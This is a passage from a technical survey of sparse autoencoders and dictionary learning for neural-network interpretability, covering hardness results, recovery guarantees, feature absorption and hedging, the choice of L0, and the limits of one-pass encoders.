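The smallest error therefore gives the densest cut. To drop the requirement that coefficients equal 1, Razaviyayn and colleagues add one more dimension, in which every activation has the same large value, 6N⁷. After suitable scaling of the atoms, any coefficient that isn't very close to 1 would fail to reproduce this value and cause a large error.

The result holds even if an algorithm may exceed the minimum error slightly, but this allowance shrinks like 1/N³ as the number of activations, N, grows. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out quickly finding an SAE with a few per cent more error than the best possible one, which a researcher would happily accept. Neither hardness result is strictly about training SAEs, because both allow any codes, whereas an SAE must compute its codes with its encoder. For arbitrary data, Razaviyayn and colleagues guarantee only that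 their own algorithms converge to stationary points, where no small change to the dictionary or codes gives a first-order improvement. These points may be far from the best solution.

### Recovering a planted square dictionary

These proofs use activations that encode puzzles about networks, whereas a planted model generates activations from random codes. *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (Spielman, Wang and Wright, 2012) gave the first algorithm proven to succeed in such a model. It handles the square case, which Tillmann later proved hard in general.

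Each row of Z lists one atom's coefficients across all the activations. If the nonzero entries fall at random, a mixture of two rows has almost as many nonzero entries as the two rows together. The true rows are therefore the sparsest vectors that anyone can form by combining rows of X. Spielman and colleagues look for them one at a time by solving

minimize ‖wᵀX‖₁ subject to rᵀw = 1

The constraint rules out the useless answer w = 0. The method sets r to one of the activations, or to the sum of two, which favours an atom with a large coefficient in r. Each problem is a linear program. Solving one for each activation, or each pair, and keeping the sparsest independent answers recovers the whole dictionary with high probability. So a fast algorithm solves random instances of matrix sparsification, although the problem is NP-hard in the worst case.

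The linear programming method of Spielman and colleagues needs about m² log² m activations and codes with at most about √m nonzero entries. They also prove that about m log m activations determine the dictionary uniquely, even when a small constant fraction of each code is nonzero. But above about √(m log m) nonzero entries, their linear programs fail with high probability, because a dense combination of rows has a smaller L1 norm than any true row. For the square case, Sun, Qu and Wright (2015), in *Complete Dictionary Recovery over the Sphere*, instead minimize a smooth function over unit vectors.

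### Overcomplete dictionaries

With more atoms than dimensions, D has no inverse and the row trick fails. *New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries* (Arora, Ge and Moitra, 2013) avoids the circular dependence between codes and dictionary by first finding which activations share an atom. The method links two activations if their inner product exceeds 1/2 in absolute value. If the atoms have low coherence and the coefficients have random signs, linked activations almost certainly share an atom.

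Activations connected by a chain of links may not all share the same atom, because one activation may share an atom with a second and a different atom with a third. To check whether three activations all share the same atom, the algorithm counts how many others are linked to all three. The count is much larger if they do. This yields one cluster per atom, containing every activation in which the atom is active, and each activation belongs to several clusters. The direction in which a cluster varies most is roughly its atom, so this stage estimates the atoms without inferring any codes.

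*Learning Sparsely Used Overcomplete Dictionaries via Alternating Minimization* (Agarwal, Anandkumar and colleagues, 2013) analyses the more familiar approach, which infers codes by L1 minimization, sets small coefficients to zero, refits the dictionary by least squares and repeats. If the starting dictionary is close enough to the true one, the error at least halves in every round. The proof requires every starting atom to be within 1/(2,592k²) of its true direction, or about 0.0000004 for k = 32. Taken literally, the proof's constants also require more than 2 billion dimensions, even when k = 1.

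The method works much better in experiments than the theorem guarantees. In a test with 100 dimensions, 200 atoms and three active atoms per sample, a separate initialization procedure gave an error of 0.56, compared with about 0.99 for a random guess. Alternating minimization then reduced the error to one millionth. In another experiment, the number of samples needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of atoms, whereas the theorem requires it to grow with the square of that number.

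Barak, Kelner and Steurer (2014), in *Dictionary Learning and Tensor Decomposition via the Sum-of-Squares Method*, allow far more active atoms. They use the activations to build a polynomial in a direction u. It approximates the sum, over all atoms, of a high power of each atom's inner product with u, which is large when u is close to an atom. When a constant fraction of the atoms is active, the approximation stays inaccurate however many activations there are, so they use sum-of-squares, a family of increasingly large convex programs that can tolerate a lot of noise. The running time is quasi-polynomial when the fraction of active atoms is a small constant.

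The table below compares these results with a 2015 algorithm that resembles an SAE. It leaves out constants. There are m dimensions, n atoms, k active atoms per code and p activations, and μ is the coherence.

| Algorithm | Dictionary | Largest k | Assumptions on the codes | Activations | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spielman and colleagues | Square, invertible | √m | Entries nonzero independently, with equal probability; symmetric values | m² log² m | Polynomial; about one linear program per activation |
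| Arora, Ge and Moitra | Overcomplete, low coherence | Smaller of 1/(μ log m) and n^(2/5) | Similar frequencies; triples of atoms not much more common than chance; random signs | (n²/k² + nk²) log n | p²m |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Overcomplete, with RIP; low coherence for initialization | m^(1/6) from a good start; smaller of m^(1/9) and n^(1/8) overall | Every set of k atoms equally likely; independent values | n² log n | One L1 problem per activation per round |
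| Barak and colleagues | Overcomplete | m^(1−γ) for any γ > 0 | Weaker than Arora, Ge and Moitra's | At least n² | m to a power that grows as the permitted error shrinks |
| Arora and colleagues (2015) | At most a constant times m atoms, low coherence | 1/(μ log m) | Similar frequencies; pairs close to chance; random signs | nk per round, with logarithmic factors | mnp per round; nm²p to initialize |

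### An algorithm with a one-pass encoder

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2015), in *Simple, Efficient, and Neural Algorithms for Sparse Coding*, set out to explain why simple alternating methods beat the algorithms with guarantees on speed, data and accuracy. One of the algorithms they analyse infers codes in a single pass, much like an SAE with tied weights. Suppose every active coefficient has an absolute value of at least C. Starting from a rough dictionary, the algorithm repeats these steps:

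1. Take a fresh batch of activations.
2. For each activation x, compute its inner product with every atom. Keep the values that are at least C/2 in absolute value, and set the rest to zero. This is the code z.
3. Compute the residual x − Dz.
4. For each atom, multiply each residual by the sign of that atom's coefficient (0 if the atom is inactive), and average over the batch.
5. Move the atom a step in the direction of this average.

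For example, an atom's true direction might be (1, 0) and its current estimate (0.96, 0.28). When x is (1, 0), the inner product is 0.96 and the residual is (0.08, −0.27). When x is (−1, 0), the inner product and the residual both change sign, so their contribution to the average is the same. Moving the atom by half of this average gives about (1.00, 0.15), which roughly halves the error.

Other active atoms also leave traces in the residual, but their signs are random, so most of these traces cancel in the average. The encoder only has to identify the active atoms and their signs, not accurate coefficients. Arora and colleagues prove that it almost always succeeds if every estimated atom is within about 1/log m of the true one. The error then shrinks by a constant factor in each round until it reaches about √(k/m). With k = 32 and m = 2,304, this is 0.12, ignoring constant factors, which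 corresponds to an inner product of 0.99 between the learned atom and the true one. A more elaborate update removes almost all of the remaining error.

To find a starting dictionary, the algorithm picks two activations u and v, weights every other activation x by ⟨x, u⟩⟨x, v⟩, and finds the direction in which the weighted activations vary most. If u and v share exactly one atom, activations containing that atom dominate, and the direction is close to that atom. With 16,384 equally common atoms and 32 active at a time, about one pair in 16 shares any. If one direction clearly stands out, the algorithm adds it to the starting dictionary unless a similar one is already there. Arora and colleagues point out that this can work even when the number of atoms is unknown.

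The result shows that a one-pass encoder like an SAE's can be good enough to learn a dictionary, even though it can't solve sparse inference in general. But an ordinary SAE doesn't use this initialization. Arora and colleagues observed that random starts often work in practice but could not explain why. In Spielman and colleagues' simulations, though, two popular alternating methods sometimes got stuck in local optima on quite sparse problems, even with the best of five random starts.

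### How far these limits extend

Most of the guarantees hold only up to about √m active atoms, which is 48 for m = 2,304, and logarithmic factors and constants lower this limit further. Arora and colleagues report that alternating minimization also doesn't appear to work much beyond this range in experiments, and conclude that exceeding it will require new ideas.

These are limits on particular methods. Proving average-case hardness would require a result about every fast algorithm, or at least about a broad class such as statistical-query algorithms, which access the data only through approximate averages. Spielman and colleagues' negative theorem covers one family of linear programs, and Tillmann's and Razaviyayn and colleagues' reductions produce specially constructed data. Gupte and colleagues' lattice construction gives average-case hardness, but for inferring codes when the matrix is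 known.

Barak and colleagues' algorithm is direct evidence that √m isn't a limit for all methods. But Arora and colleagues explain that a useful dictionary usually needs an error of around 1/k per atom, and the algorithm's running time becomes exponential at that accuracy. This leaves a large gap between what random data determine and what practical algorithms with guarantees can recover.

### Comparing the assumptions with a language model

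The theorems in the table assume that features are active about equally often. In an SAE with 16,384 latents and 32 active at a time, the average latent is active on one token in 512. But a feature for a little-known person, active less than once in a million tokens, is rarer by a factor of about 2,000 or more. It would appear at most about 50 times in fifty million activations. An algorithm can't recover a feature that never appears in the data, and a feature that appears this rarely has little effect on the average loss.

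Features of language also occur together in ways that the models exclude or restrict. Suppose a feature for Paris and a feature for French place names are each active on one token in 1,000. If they were independent, both would be active on one token in a million. If the Paris feature is active only when the other one is, they are active together 1,000 times as often, which makes them harder for a clustering algorithm to separate. A second theorem by Arora, Ge and Moitra tolerates much stronger correlations, but it recovers the dictionary only approximately and allows at most about m^(1/4) active atoms, which is around 7 for m = 2,304.

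Another problem is the assumption of random signs, which make interference cancel in both the encoder and the dictionary update. An SAE's coefficients are usually non-negative, so if two features often occur together, the average used to estimate each one consistently includes some of the other. Arora, Ge and Moitra's method of taking the direction of greatest variation in each cluster doesn't need coefficients to average zero, provided the clusters are already correct. The requirement that active coefficients stay well above zero is also doubtful for a language model, where a feature might be only weakly active.

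Low coherence is hard to achieve even with random directions. A random dictionary with 2,304 dimensions and 16,384 atoms has a coherence of about 0.12, so the limit 1/(μ log m) allows about one active atom, ignoring constant factors. Agarwal and colleagues use the RIP instead of coherence in their analysis of the alternating step, but they require an RIP constant below 0.1. The random dictionary fails this condition too, because its RIP constant is at least as large as its coherence. A language model's features could easily have higher coherence, because related concepts may have similar directions.

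These mismatches mean the guarantees don't apply, but they don't show that learning fails. Agarwal and colleagues' experiment succeeded with 100 dimensions, although their proof would require billions.

Most of the algorithms also take the number of atoms as given. An SAE's designer has to choose the number of latents before training, but nobody knows how many features a language model has. If there are more features than latents, some features can't have a latent of their own, however well the training goes.

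## When the best-scoring dictionary is not the true one

An SAE can learn the wrong dictionary for three reasons. Several dictionaries may fit the activations equally well, so the data can't determine which is true. A wrong dictionary may have a lower loss than the true one. Or the true dictionary may have the lowest loss, but training gets stuck before reaching it. Unlimited computing power would help only with the third problem, because in the first two cases even the dictionary with the lowest loss can be wrong.

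### When the data fit more than one dictionary

If L0 is unlimited, even random atoms can reconstruct every activation perfectly, and perfect reconstruction with the wrong atoms is still possible when the encoder is limited to one pass. For example, suppose the features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the four atoms are (0.71, 0.71), (0.71, −0.71) and their opposites. A ReLU encoder that uses the same four directions turns the activation (1, 0) into a coefficient of 0.71 on each of the first two atoms, which add up to (1, 0). This autoencoder reconstructs every vector in the plane perfectly, but none of its atoms lies along either feature.

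In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) trained a model on data generated from four known features. The loss fell almost to zero, although none of the learned directions matched a feature. The loss they analyse is squared error alone, with no penalty on the codes. The model had already minimized this loss, so further training would not have helped.

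In the plane example, the rotated atoms need two active latents where the true dictionary needs one, so a limit on L0 would rule them out. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) gives conditions under which sparsity leaves only one dictionary. Two different codes with at most k active atoms must never produce the same activation, which is guaranteed if the dictionary's spark is greater than 2k. The data must also include several sufficiently varied activations for each combination of k atoms. Any dictionary of the same size that reproduces the data with equally sparse codes is then the true one, up to the order and scale of its atoms. With 16,384 atoms and k = 32, there are about 10⁹⁹ combinations, so no dataset could contain them all. Smaller datasets may still determine the dictionary, but these conditions don't guarantee it.

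Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, prove a uniqueness result that holds even when the number of atoms is unknown. They assume non-negative codes and four further conditions:

- Each activation contains at most a fixed number of features, however many features there are in total.
- A feature's average coefficient, when it is active, is not negligible.
- Among the activations that contain one feature, the share that also contain any particular other feature is far below 1/√n, where n is the number of features.
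- The inner product between any two features, scaled to length 1, is close to zero.

Any other dictionary that meets these conditions and reproduces the data must contain nearly the same features, or split some of them into several atoms that combine to give the original. The condition on shared activations is the hardest to accept for a language model. With 16,384 features, 1/√n is 1/128, so the condition requires every other feature to be present in far less than 0.8% of the activations that contain the Paris feature. A feature for French place names would be present in nearly all of them. The threshold also seems to matter in practice. When Chen and colleagues simulated 256 features, their training method recovered sharply fewer of them as the share of activations that features had in common approached 1/√256, or 1/16.

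Even if every training run found the same dictionary, the codes might still be ambiguous. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that for some dictionaries, every continuous encoder has an equally accurate alternative that activates different atoms on some inputs. The four-atom dictionary used earlier to test OMP has a similar ambiguity.

Their remedy is a weaker version of the RIP that covers only the combinations of atoms that occur in the data. It pools the active atoms of two independently drawn activations and requires the dictionary to nearly preserve the length of every code on that pool. Checking the full RIP is NP-hard, but a researcher can estimate this version from samples and penalize violations in the loss. For a pool of two atoms, the penalty is the square of their inner product. If two SAEs both meet the condition, reconstruct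 well and use sufficiently varied combinations of atoms, their dictionaries and codes must nearly agree.

This guarantees only that two SAEs agree. Nelson and colleagues point out that agreement is necessary for finding true features, but two runs could agree on the same wrong dictionary. In their experiments on Pythia-160M, the penalty reduced the measured violation from 0.183 to 0.114. Different runs then agreed more on which atoms were active when OMP computed the codes, but less when the SAE's own encoder did.

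### Features that cancel out

In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a case in which the dictionary is right but the codes are not. They study SAEs with tied weights, no biases and no L1 penalty. If the overlapping features point in opposite directions or form a polygon, the true features are an optimal choice of weights.

Suppose three features lie along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), with strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. Together they give the activation (0.5, 0.2). The encoder reconstructs this perfectly with strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, but the second feature, which was the strongest, now looks weaker than the first, and the third is missing. Cui and colleagues call this "feature shrinking". Better inference can't undo it, because the activation would be the same if the second feature had a strength of 0.2 and the third were off.

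In feature vanishing, more of the code is lost. Three features at 120° to one another, with strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, produce a code of 0.3, 0 and 0. The encoder causes some of this loss. The three directions add up to zero, so we can subtract 0.3 from every strength without changing the activation, which leaves 0.4, 0.2 and 0. A better inference method could find that code and detect the first two features, but the activation contains no evidence of the third.

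Neither problem arises when only one feature is active at a time. Cui and colleagues prove that as features become so sparse that almost no activation contains two of them, the true features are optimal weights and the codes are correct. If the SAE has as many latents as there are features, this is the only optimal solution. But SAEs for language models often have dozens of latents active at once. The theorem also assumes that no two features have a positive inner product, which is possible for at most 2m directions in m dimensions. In 2,304 dimensions, the limit is 4,608 features, well below the 16,384 latents of a realistic SAE.

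As a partial remedy, Cui and colleagues give less weight in the loss to errors in dimensions where many features overlap. An SAE minimizes the error in the activation, but a researcher wants the smallest error in the code, and the gap between the two depends on how much the features overlap. Because the true features are unknown, the method uses variance to guess which dimensions have the most overlap. On synthetic data with many active features, the weighted loss gave more accurate codes. On Pythia-160M, it raised an interpretability score in all 12 layers, by 3.8 percentage points on average. This score measures how well a language model can use a written description of a latent to predict when the latent will be active, so a latent could score well without matching a true feature. No weighting can recover the strengths of 1.0 and 0.8 in the first example, because the SAE receives only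 their difference.

### A general feature and a specific one

Sparsity can also make the wrong dictionary score better than the true one. Suppose a network has a feature for dogs along (1, 0) and one for labradors along (0, 1). Every text about a labrador is also about a dog, so labradors give the activation (1, 1) and other dogs give (1, 0).

The true dictionary and a dictionary with the atoms (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) both reproduce the two activations perfectly, but the second uses only one atom for each activation. For a labrador, this reduces L0 from 2 to 1 and L1 from 2 to 1.41, so the wrong dictionary has the lower loss under either penalty. More data or a better optimizer would make an SAE more likely to learn the wrong dictionary.

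Researchers call this feature absorption. The labrador latent has absorbed the dog direction, and the dog latent is zero whenever the dog is a labrador. Someone who uses the dog latent to find every text about dogs will miss the labradors, even though the latent looks correct on every text where it is active. A latent for deception could have a similar gap if a specific form of deception has its own latent.

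*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) shows that the true atoms for a general feature and a specific one that depends on it, such as dog and labrador, are not even a local minimum of the dictionary learning loss. If the labrador atom tilts slightly towards the dog direction, each labrador activation needs a little less of the dog atom, which lowers L1. If labradors sometimes appeared without the dog feature, reproducing those activations exactly with the tilted atom would require a negative coefficient for dog, which would add to L1. They never do, so the true pair is unstable. Roughly, two features are stable only if each still varies over its full range when the other is off.

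Features that are never active together are always stable, so learning tends to replace "dog" and "labrador" with "labrador" and "other dogs". A wider dictionary makes this worse. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* finds that with unlimited width, features keep splitting until every direction that occurs in the data has its own atom. These results assume that codes are chosen freely rather than computed by an SAE's encoder, and the tests are mostly on small artificial datasets.

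A dictionary that is too narrow causes a different error. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, show that an SAE with fewer latents than there are features mixes correlated features. Suppose the SAE has room for only one latent and one dog text in five is about a labrador. A latent along the true dog direction leaves an average squared error of 0.20, because it misses the labrador part. Tilting it toward the labrador direction, to (0.97, 0.23), reduces the error to 0.15. The tilt slightly worsens the reconstruction of other dogs but improves that of labradors by more.

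Hedging comes from minimizing reconstruction error, so it occurs even without a sparsity penalty. Chanin and colleagues think it almost certain that SAEs for language models have too few latents and that the underlying features are correlated. They also find that narrower SAEs hedge more. Adding latents to reduce hedging, however, risks more splitting and absorption.

### Choosing the wrong L0

An SAE with enough latents still hedges if too few of them may be active at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, tested this on five orthogonal features in 20 dimensions, so there was no superposition. Each feature was active 40% of the time, for an average of two per activation, and one feature was positively correlated with each of the other four.

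They used a version of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents (L0) across a batch. With an L0 of 2, the SAE learned all five features. When they set L0 to 1.8 and started the SAE at the correct solution, training moved it away. The latents for the other four features each picked up some of the shared one. When they made the correlations negative, these latents picked up a negative component of the shared feature instead. A latent for French poetry might therefore contain a small negative Harry Potter component because the two rarely occur together.

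A larger test had 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE with the true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when L0 is too low, the true dictionary isn't a local minimum of the expected error. When L0 was too high, at 18, some latents also mixed features, but many remained correct, whereas at 5 every latent was affected.

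This undermines the usual way of comparing SAEs, which is to plot reconstruction error against L0 and prefer the lower curve. At a low L0, the SAE with mixed features would score better than the one with true features. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) proposes adding a third measure, which is how much each latent mixes features.

The right L0 is difficult to find when the true features are unknown. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use the average absolute inner product between the SAE's atoms, since atoms that contain parts of the same features overlap more. In the test with 50 features, this average was lowest at the true L0 of 11. For SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2b, a Google language model, the method gave the same L0 at which simple classifiers were best at detecting known concepts from a few latents. They conclude that most SAEs in common use have too low an L0. But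 the features in their main tests were orthogonal, and a language model's related features may overlap even in a perfect dictionary.

### Information that the loss ignores

An SAE for a vision model usually treats each patch of an image as a separate activation. Mencattini and colleagues show that shuffling the patches doesn't change the loss, so training doesn't favour using the same atom for neighbouring patches of one object. In practice, a latent for grass may be inactive on some patches of a lawn, where other latents activate instead. But neighbouring patches carry information about one another. In activations from the vision model DINOv2, a patch's neighbours predicted it better than the same number of random patches from the same image.

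To use this information, Mencattini and colleagues split each code into a smooth part, for content that neighbouring patches share, and a local part, for edges and small objects. The loss penalizes neighbouring patches whose smooth parts differ or whose local parts are too similar. On synthetic data with such spatial patterns, this improved recovery of the true concepts in 288 of 300 settings. On DINOv2, the latents matched whole regions and labelled concepts better, but the SAE reconstructed fine detail less accurately. So if the designer knows what structure to expect, a more informative loss can help select between explanations that score equally well under the ordinary loss.

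### Training that gets stuck

Even when the true dictionary has the lowest loss, gradient descent may fail to find it. Tang and colleagues describe the loss as piecewise biconvex. If the encoder is fixed, the codes are too, so finding the best decoder is a least-squares problem, which is convex. If the decoder is fixed, finding the best encoder is convex within each "piece", a region of encoder weights that share an activation pattern, meaning that the same features activate the same latents. These results are for an approximate loss that considers features one at a time, which is close to the real loss only if fewer than one feature is active on average.

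A function can be convex in each of two variables separately without being convex in both together. For example, (1 − ab)² is convex in a when b is fixed, and in b when a is fixed. At a = b = 0 its value is 1, and changing either variable alone has no effect, but changing both to 1 lowers it to 0. A point where changing either variable alone can't lower the value is called a partial minimum.

Tang and colleagues describe an SAE with two latents, only one of which can be active at a time, and two features to reconstruct, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Latent 1 responds equally to both features and has the decoder direction (0.5, 0.5), while latent 2 is dead (never active). The SAE reconstructs both features as (0.5, 0.5), for a total squared error of 1. As long as latent 1 stays active for both features, no change to the encoder alone or the decoder alone reduces the error. If each feature had its own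 latent, the error would be 0.

They prove that such partial minima are common. If some encoder can divide the features among the latents so that at least one latent responds to several features, there is a partial minimum with that same division and a positive loss. But a partial minimum need not trap gradient descent, which changes the encoder and decoder together. In the example, we can turn latent 1's encoder and decoder together towards (1, 0) without changing the total error, until latent 2 can take over (0, 1). The theorem therefore shows that training could stall in many places, but not how often it does.

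Experiments give evidence that SAE training gets stuck. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started one SAE with an L0 of 2 and gradually raised it to the correct value of 11. It still ended with many wrong latents, whereas SAEs whose L0 was 11 throughout, or was lowered from 20 to 11, learned the correct features. Dead latents are another sign, because a latent that is never active gets no gradient from the reconstruction error. Tang and colleagues trained an SAE with 131,072 latents on Llama 3.1 8B and periodically reset its dead latents towards parts of the activations that it reconstructed poorly. The final loss was lower than without resets, so ordinary training had not reached the minimum.

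Tang and colleagues also explain absorption as a partial minimum, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the dictionary with absorption has the lowest loss in the labrador example. Escaping from poor minima would lead training towards it. They also propose feature anchoring, which instead changes the loss to keep some latents near directions the researcher already knows. Anchoring improved recovery of the remaining features for most of the SAE designs they tested on synthetic data. On a real network, the researcher has to know some features in advance, and the anchors may be wrong.

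## What a one-pass encoder cannot compute

An SAE that has learned the true dictionary still has to infer the codes. Its encoder computes each latent from a single weighted sum of the activation's entries. Even with the best possible weights, it gets some codes wrong, including some that a slower method finds easily.

### The amortization gap

The term comes from variational inference, a set of methods for approximating probability distributions that are too hard to compute exactly. A variational autoencoder models each input as the product of hidden variables and estimates which values of those variables are likely, using a simple family of distributions such as Gaussians. *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) splits the resulting error in two. The approximation gap is the loss from using even the best Gaussian for each input. The amortization gap is the further loss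 from using one trained encoder to choose the Gaussian for every input. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) attributes most of the total error to amortization, but argues that a limited encoder can be useful because a very flexible one overfits the training data.

Mencattini and colleagues apply the idea to SAEs, whose encoders return a sparse code instead of a distribution. For a fixed dictionary D and a cost such as squared error plus λ‖z‖₁, we can write

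gap = average cost of the encoder's code − average cost of the best code for each x

Some of this gap may come from unfinished training. *From the ELBO to Maximum Likelihood* (2026) calls that part the optimization gap and uses "amortization gap" only for the loss that no encoder of the given form could avoid. The theorems below concern this unavoidable part.

In an appendix, O'Neill and colleagues also use the term more loosely, for a comparison in which each method had learned its own dictionary. A difference in scores could then come from the dictionary as well as from the inference. Only a comparison on the same dictionary, as in the formula above, measures the encoder alone. The dictionary and the inference do affect each other during training, however. *Training Variational Autoencoders with Buffered Stochastic Variational Inference* (2019) warns that a large amortization gap can pull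 the rest of the model away from the best fit to the data.

### The rank argument

O'Neill and colleagues consider n features in m dimensions, where m is less than n and up to k features are active at once, with k at least 2. They assume that the dictionary has the RIP and that m is large enough for L1 minimization to recover every such code. They prove that an encoder consisting of a matrix W followed by a ReLU must still return wrong coefficients for some codes.

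The proof uses the product G = WD, an n × n matrix. Its entry Gᵢⱼ is the input that latent i receives from feature j when feature j is active with strength 1. Suppose the encoder always returns the right code.

1. Let feature i be active alone with strength 1. Latent i must return 1, so Gᵢᵢ = 1.
2. Now let feature j be active too, also with strength 1. Latent i receives 1 + Gᵢⱼ, but it must still return 1, so Gᵢⱼ = 0.
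3. The same holds for every pair, so G is the identity matrix, which has rank n.
4. But G is the product of W and D, and the activation between them has only m entries. The rank of G is therefore at most m, which is less than n, so no such encoder exists.

The second step needs two features to be active together. If only one is active at a time, a negative Gᵢⱼ causes no error, because the ReLU turns the negative input into zero. For example, with three features at 120° in a plane, each latent receives 1 from its own feature and −0.5 from either of the others.

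O'Neill and colleagues leave biases out of the proof and state that the result extends to them, which is true if feature strengths can vary. When feature i is active alone with strength s, latent i must return s, so Gᵢᵢs + bᵢ = s. This can hold for more than one value of s only if Gᵢᵢ = 1 and bᵢ = 0, and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

### An easy problem that the encoder fails

A one-pass encoder can activate the wrong latent, as the four-atom dictionary used earlier to test OMP shows. Its atoms are d₁ = (1, 0, 0), d₂ = (0, 1, 0), d₃ = (2/3, 2/3, 1/3) and d₄ = (0, 0, 1). When d₁ and d₂ are both active with strength 1, the activation is (1, 1, 0) and the true code is (1, 1, 0, 0). An encoder with tied weights takes the inner product of the activation with each atom and gets (1, 1, 4/3, 0), so the latent for d₃ is the most active even though its feature is absent.

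Raising a threshold shared by all the latents would turn off the two correct latents before the false one. Giving latent 3 its own threshold of 4/3 would keep it off for this activation, but it would also stay off when d₃ is active alone with strength 1, because its inner product is then only 1.

Choosing the encoder weights freely doesn't solve the problem either. Latent 3 should be on for d₃ and off for both d₁ + d₂ and d₄. But d₃ equals ⅔(d₁ + d₂) + ⅓d₄, a weighted average of the other two activations, so latent 3's weighted sum for d₃ is the same average of its sums for those two. If both are below the threshold, the sum for d₃ is too. Latent 3 must therefore be wrong for at least one of the three, whatever its weights, bias and threshold.

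Yet the correct code is easy to compute. If coefficients are non-negative and at most two atoms are active, the coefficient of d₃ is the smallest of 1.5x₁, 1.5x₂ and 3x₃, which is 0 for (1, 1, 0) and 1 for d₃ itself. Subtracting d₃'s contribution from x gives the other three coefficients. An encoder with two hidden layers of ReLUs can compute the smallest of three numbers, so it can recover all of these codes exactly.

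The theorem therefore describes a limit of the architecture that is unrelated to NP-hardness. It rules out only one kind of function, does not depend on whether P equals NP, and applies even to dictionaries for which fast methods succeed. O'Neill and colleagues point out that it does not apply to iterative methods or deeper encoders, because these can refine a first estimate.

### The size of the error

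The theorem guarantees only some error on at least one code, and that error could be as small as one part in a million. But the rank of G also sets a minimum for the average interference. If every latent returns 1 for its own feature, the root-mean-square of the other entries of G can't be lower than the Welch bound, which is 0.019 for 2,304 dimensions and 16,384 atoms. This holds for both free and tied weights, and a random dictionary with tied weights comes close to the bound. With 32 other features active at strength 1, and positive and negative interference equally likely, a latent would typically receive a false contribution of about 0.11.

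So in favourable conditions the encoder's coefficients might be off by about a tenth, which many uses of SAEs could tolerate. The error can be much larger if features that often occur together have similar directions.

### Coefficients and active sets

O'Neill and colleagues leave TopK and JumpReLU encoders to future work, but the proof also applies to both when the coefficients must be exact. Both encoders select which latents are on and then pass those latents' inputs through unchanged. If feature i is active, latent i must be on and return the right strength whether or not feature j is active, so Gᵢⱼ is again zero.

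The theorem doesn't carry over in general to identifying which features are active, which may be all a researcher needs. This is a weaker requirement, because a latent's input only has to fall on the correct side of a threshold, not equal a particular value. If all active features have strength 1 and the encoder has tied weights, a single threshold can identify every active set whenever μ < 1/(2k − 1). Least squares on the active atoms would then give the exact coefficients. The same coherence condition guarantees that OMP succeeds, for the same reason.

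The result does carry over if features can have any positive strength. If an off-diagonal entry Gᵢⱼ were positive, a strong enough feature j would turn latent i on by itself. If it were negative, a strong enough feature j would turn latent i off while feature i was active. All off-diagonal entries must therefore be zero, and since the diagonal entries must be positive, G again has rank n. This argument covers ReLU and JumpReLU.

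TopK allows slightly more freedom because it only ranks the latents. A feature may add the same amount to all the other latents without changing their order. G can then be a positive diagonal matrix plus a matrix of rank 1, so its rank is at least n − 1. The contradiction still holds whenever n is greater than m + 1, as in any SAE with thousands more latents than dimensions.

With tied weights, a single threshold is guaranteed to work if the strongest active feature is less than 1/((2k − 1)μ) times as strong as the weakest. For ten active features and the lowest possible coherence for 16,384 atoms in 2,304 dimensions, this limit is about 2.7.

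### Guarantees for typical codes

These conditions cover even the worst combination of features. The question in two earlier papers is instead whether a one-pass encoder succeeds on most codes when features are active at random.

*Sparse Coding and Autoencoders* (Rangamani, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2017) studies a ReLU autoencoder with tied weights and non-negative codes. It assumes that each learned atom is within a small distance δ of the true one. The average interference on an inactive latent is then at most k(δ + μ) times the mean strength of an active feature. The paper sets the bias to cancel twice this amount. Because the coefficients vary independently, the chance that interference exceeds the bias shrinks exponentially as k grows, so an inactive latent almost always stays off.

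An active latent must also overcome the bias, which is a demanding condition. Even with a perfect dictionary and equal strengths, the proof requires kμ, the number of active features times the coherence, to be at most 1/3. With 16,384 atoms in 2,304 dimensions, this allows 17 active features at the lowest possible coherence, but only two in a random dictionary with coherence 0.12.

Rangamani and colleagues also prove that the gradient of the squared reconstruction error becomes negligible near the true dictionary as the number of atoms grows. This suggests that training might stay near the true dictionary, but it doesn't prove that training would converge to it. Their simulations used 100 dimensions, up to 4,096 atoms and only about one or two active atoms per code. They also replaced the factor of 2 in the bias with 0.3 so that the encoder would recover a large fraction of the active features.

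Nguyen, Wong and Hegde (2018), in *Autoencoders Learn Generative Linear Models*, prove that gradient descent on the reconstruction error approaches a small neighbourhood of the true dictionary at a steady rate, given unlimited data and a starting dictionary close to the true one. The proof relies on the encoder identifying the active set with high probability. For non-negative codes, this requires a coherence of at most δ/k, with δ at most about 1/log m. Ignoring constant factors, that limit is 0.004 for 2,304 dimensions and 32 active features. This is below the Welch bound for 16,384 atoms, so the guarantee doesn't apply to SAEs of this size. Nguyen and colleagues call a related limit on k "rather restrictive" and suspect it may be due to their method of proof.

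The earlier guarantees do not contradict the rank argument. O'Neill and colleagues explain that those guarantees cover most codes drawn from a particular distribution and an encoder that is already near the true dictionary, whereas their own theorem covers every sparse code and every choice of weights. The earlier guarantees also ensure only that the encoder recovers the correct active set, and sometimes the correct signs, but not the exact coefficients.

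### Explaining away

With noise, even perfect inference can't always determine which features are active. At best, it can give the probability that each feature is active, given x. In *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) ask whether a one-pass encoder could compute these probabilities.

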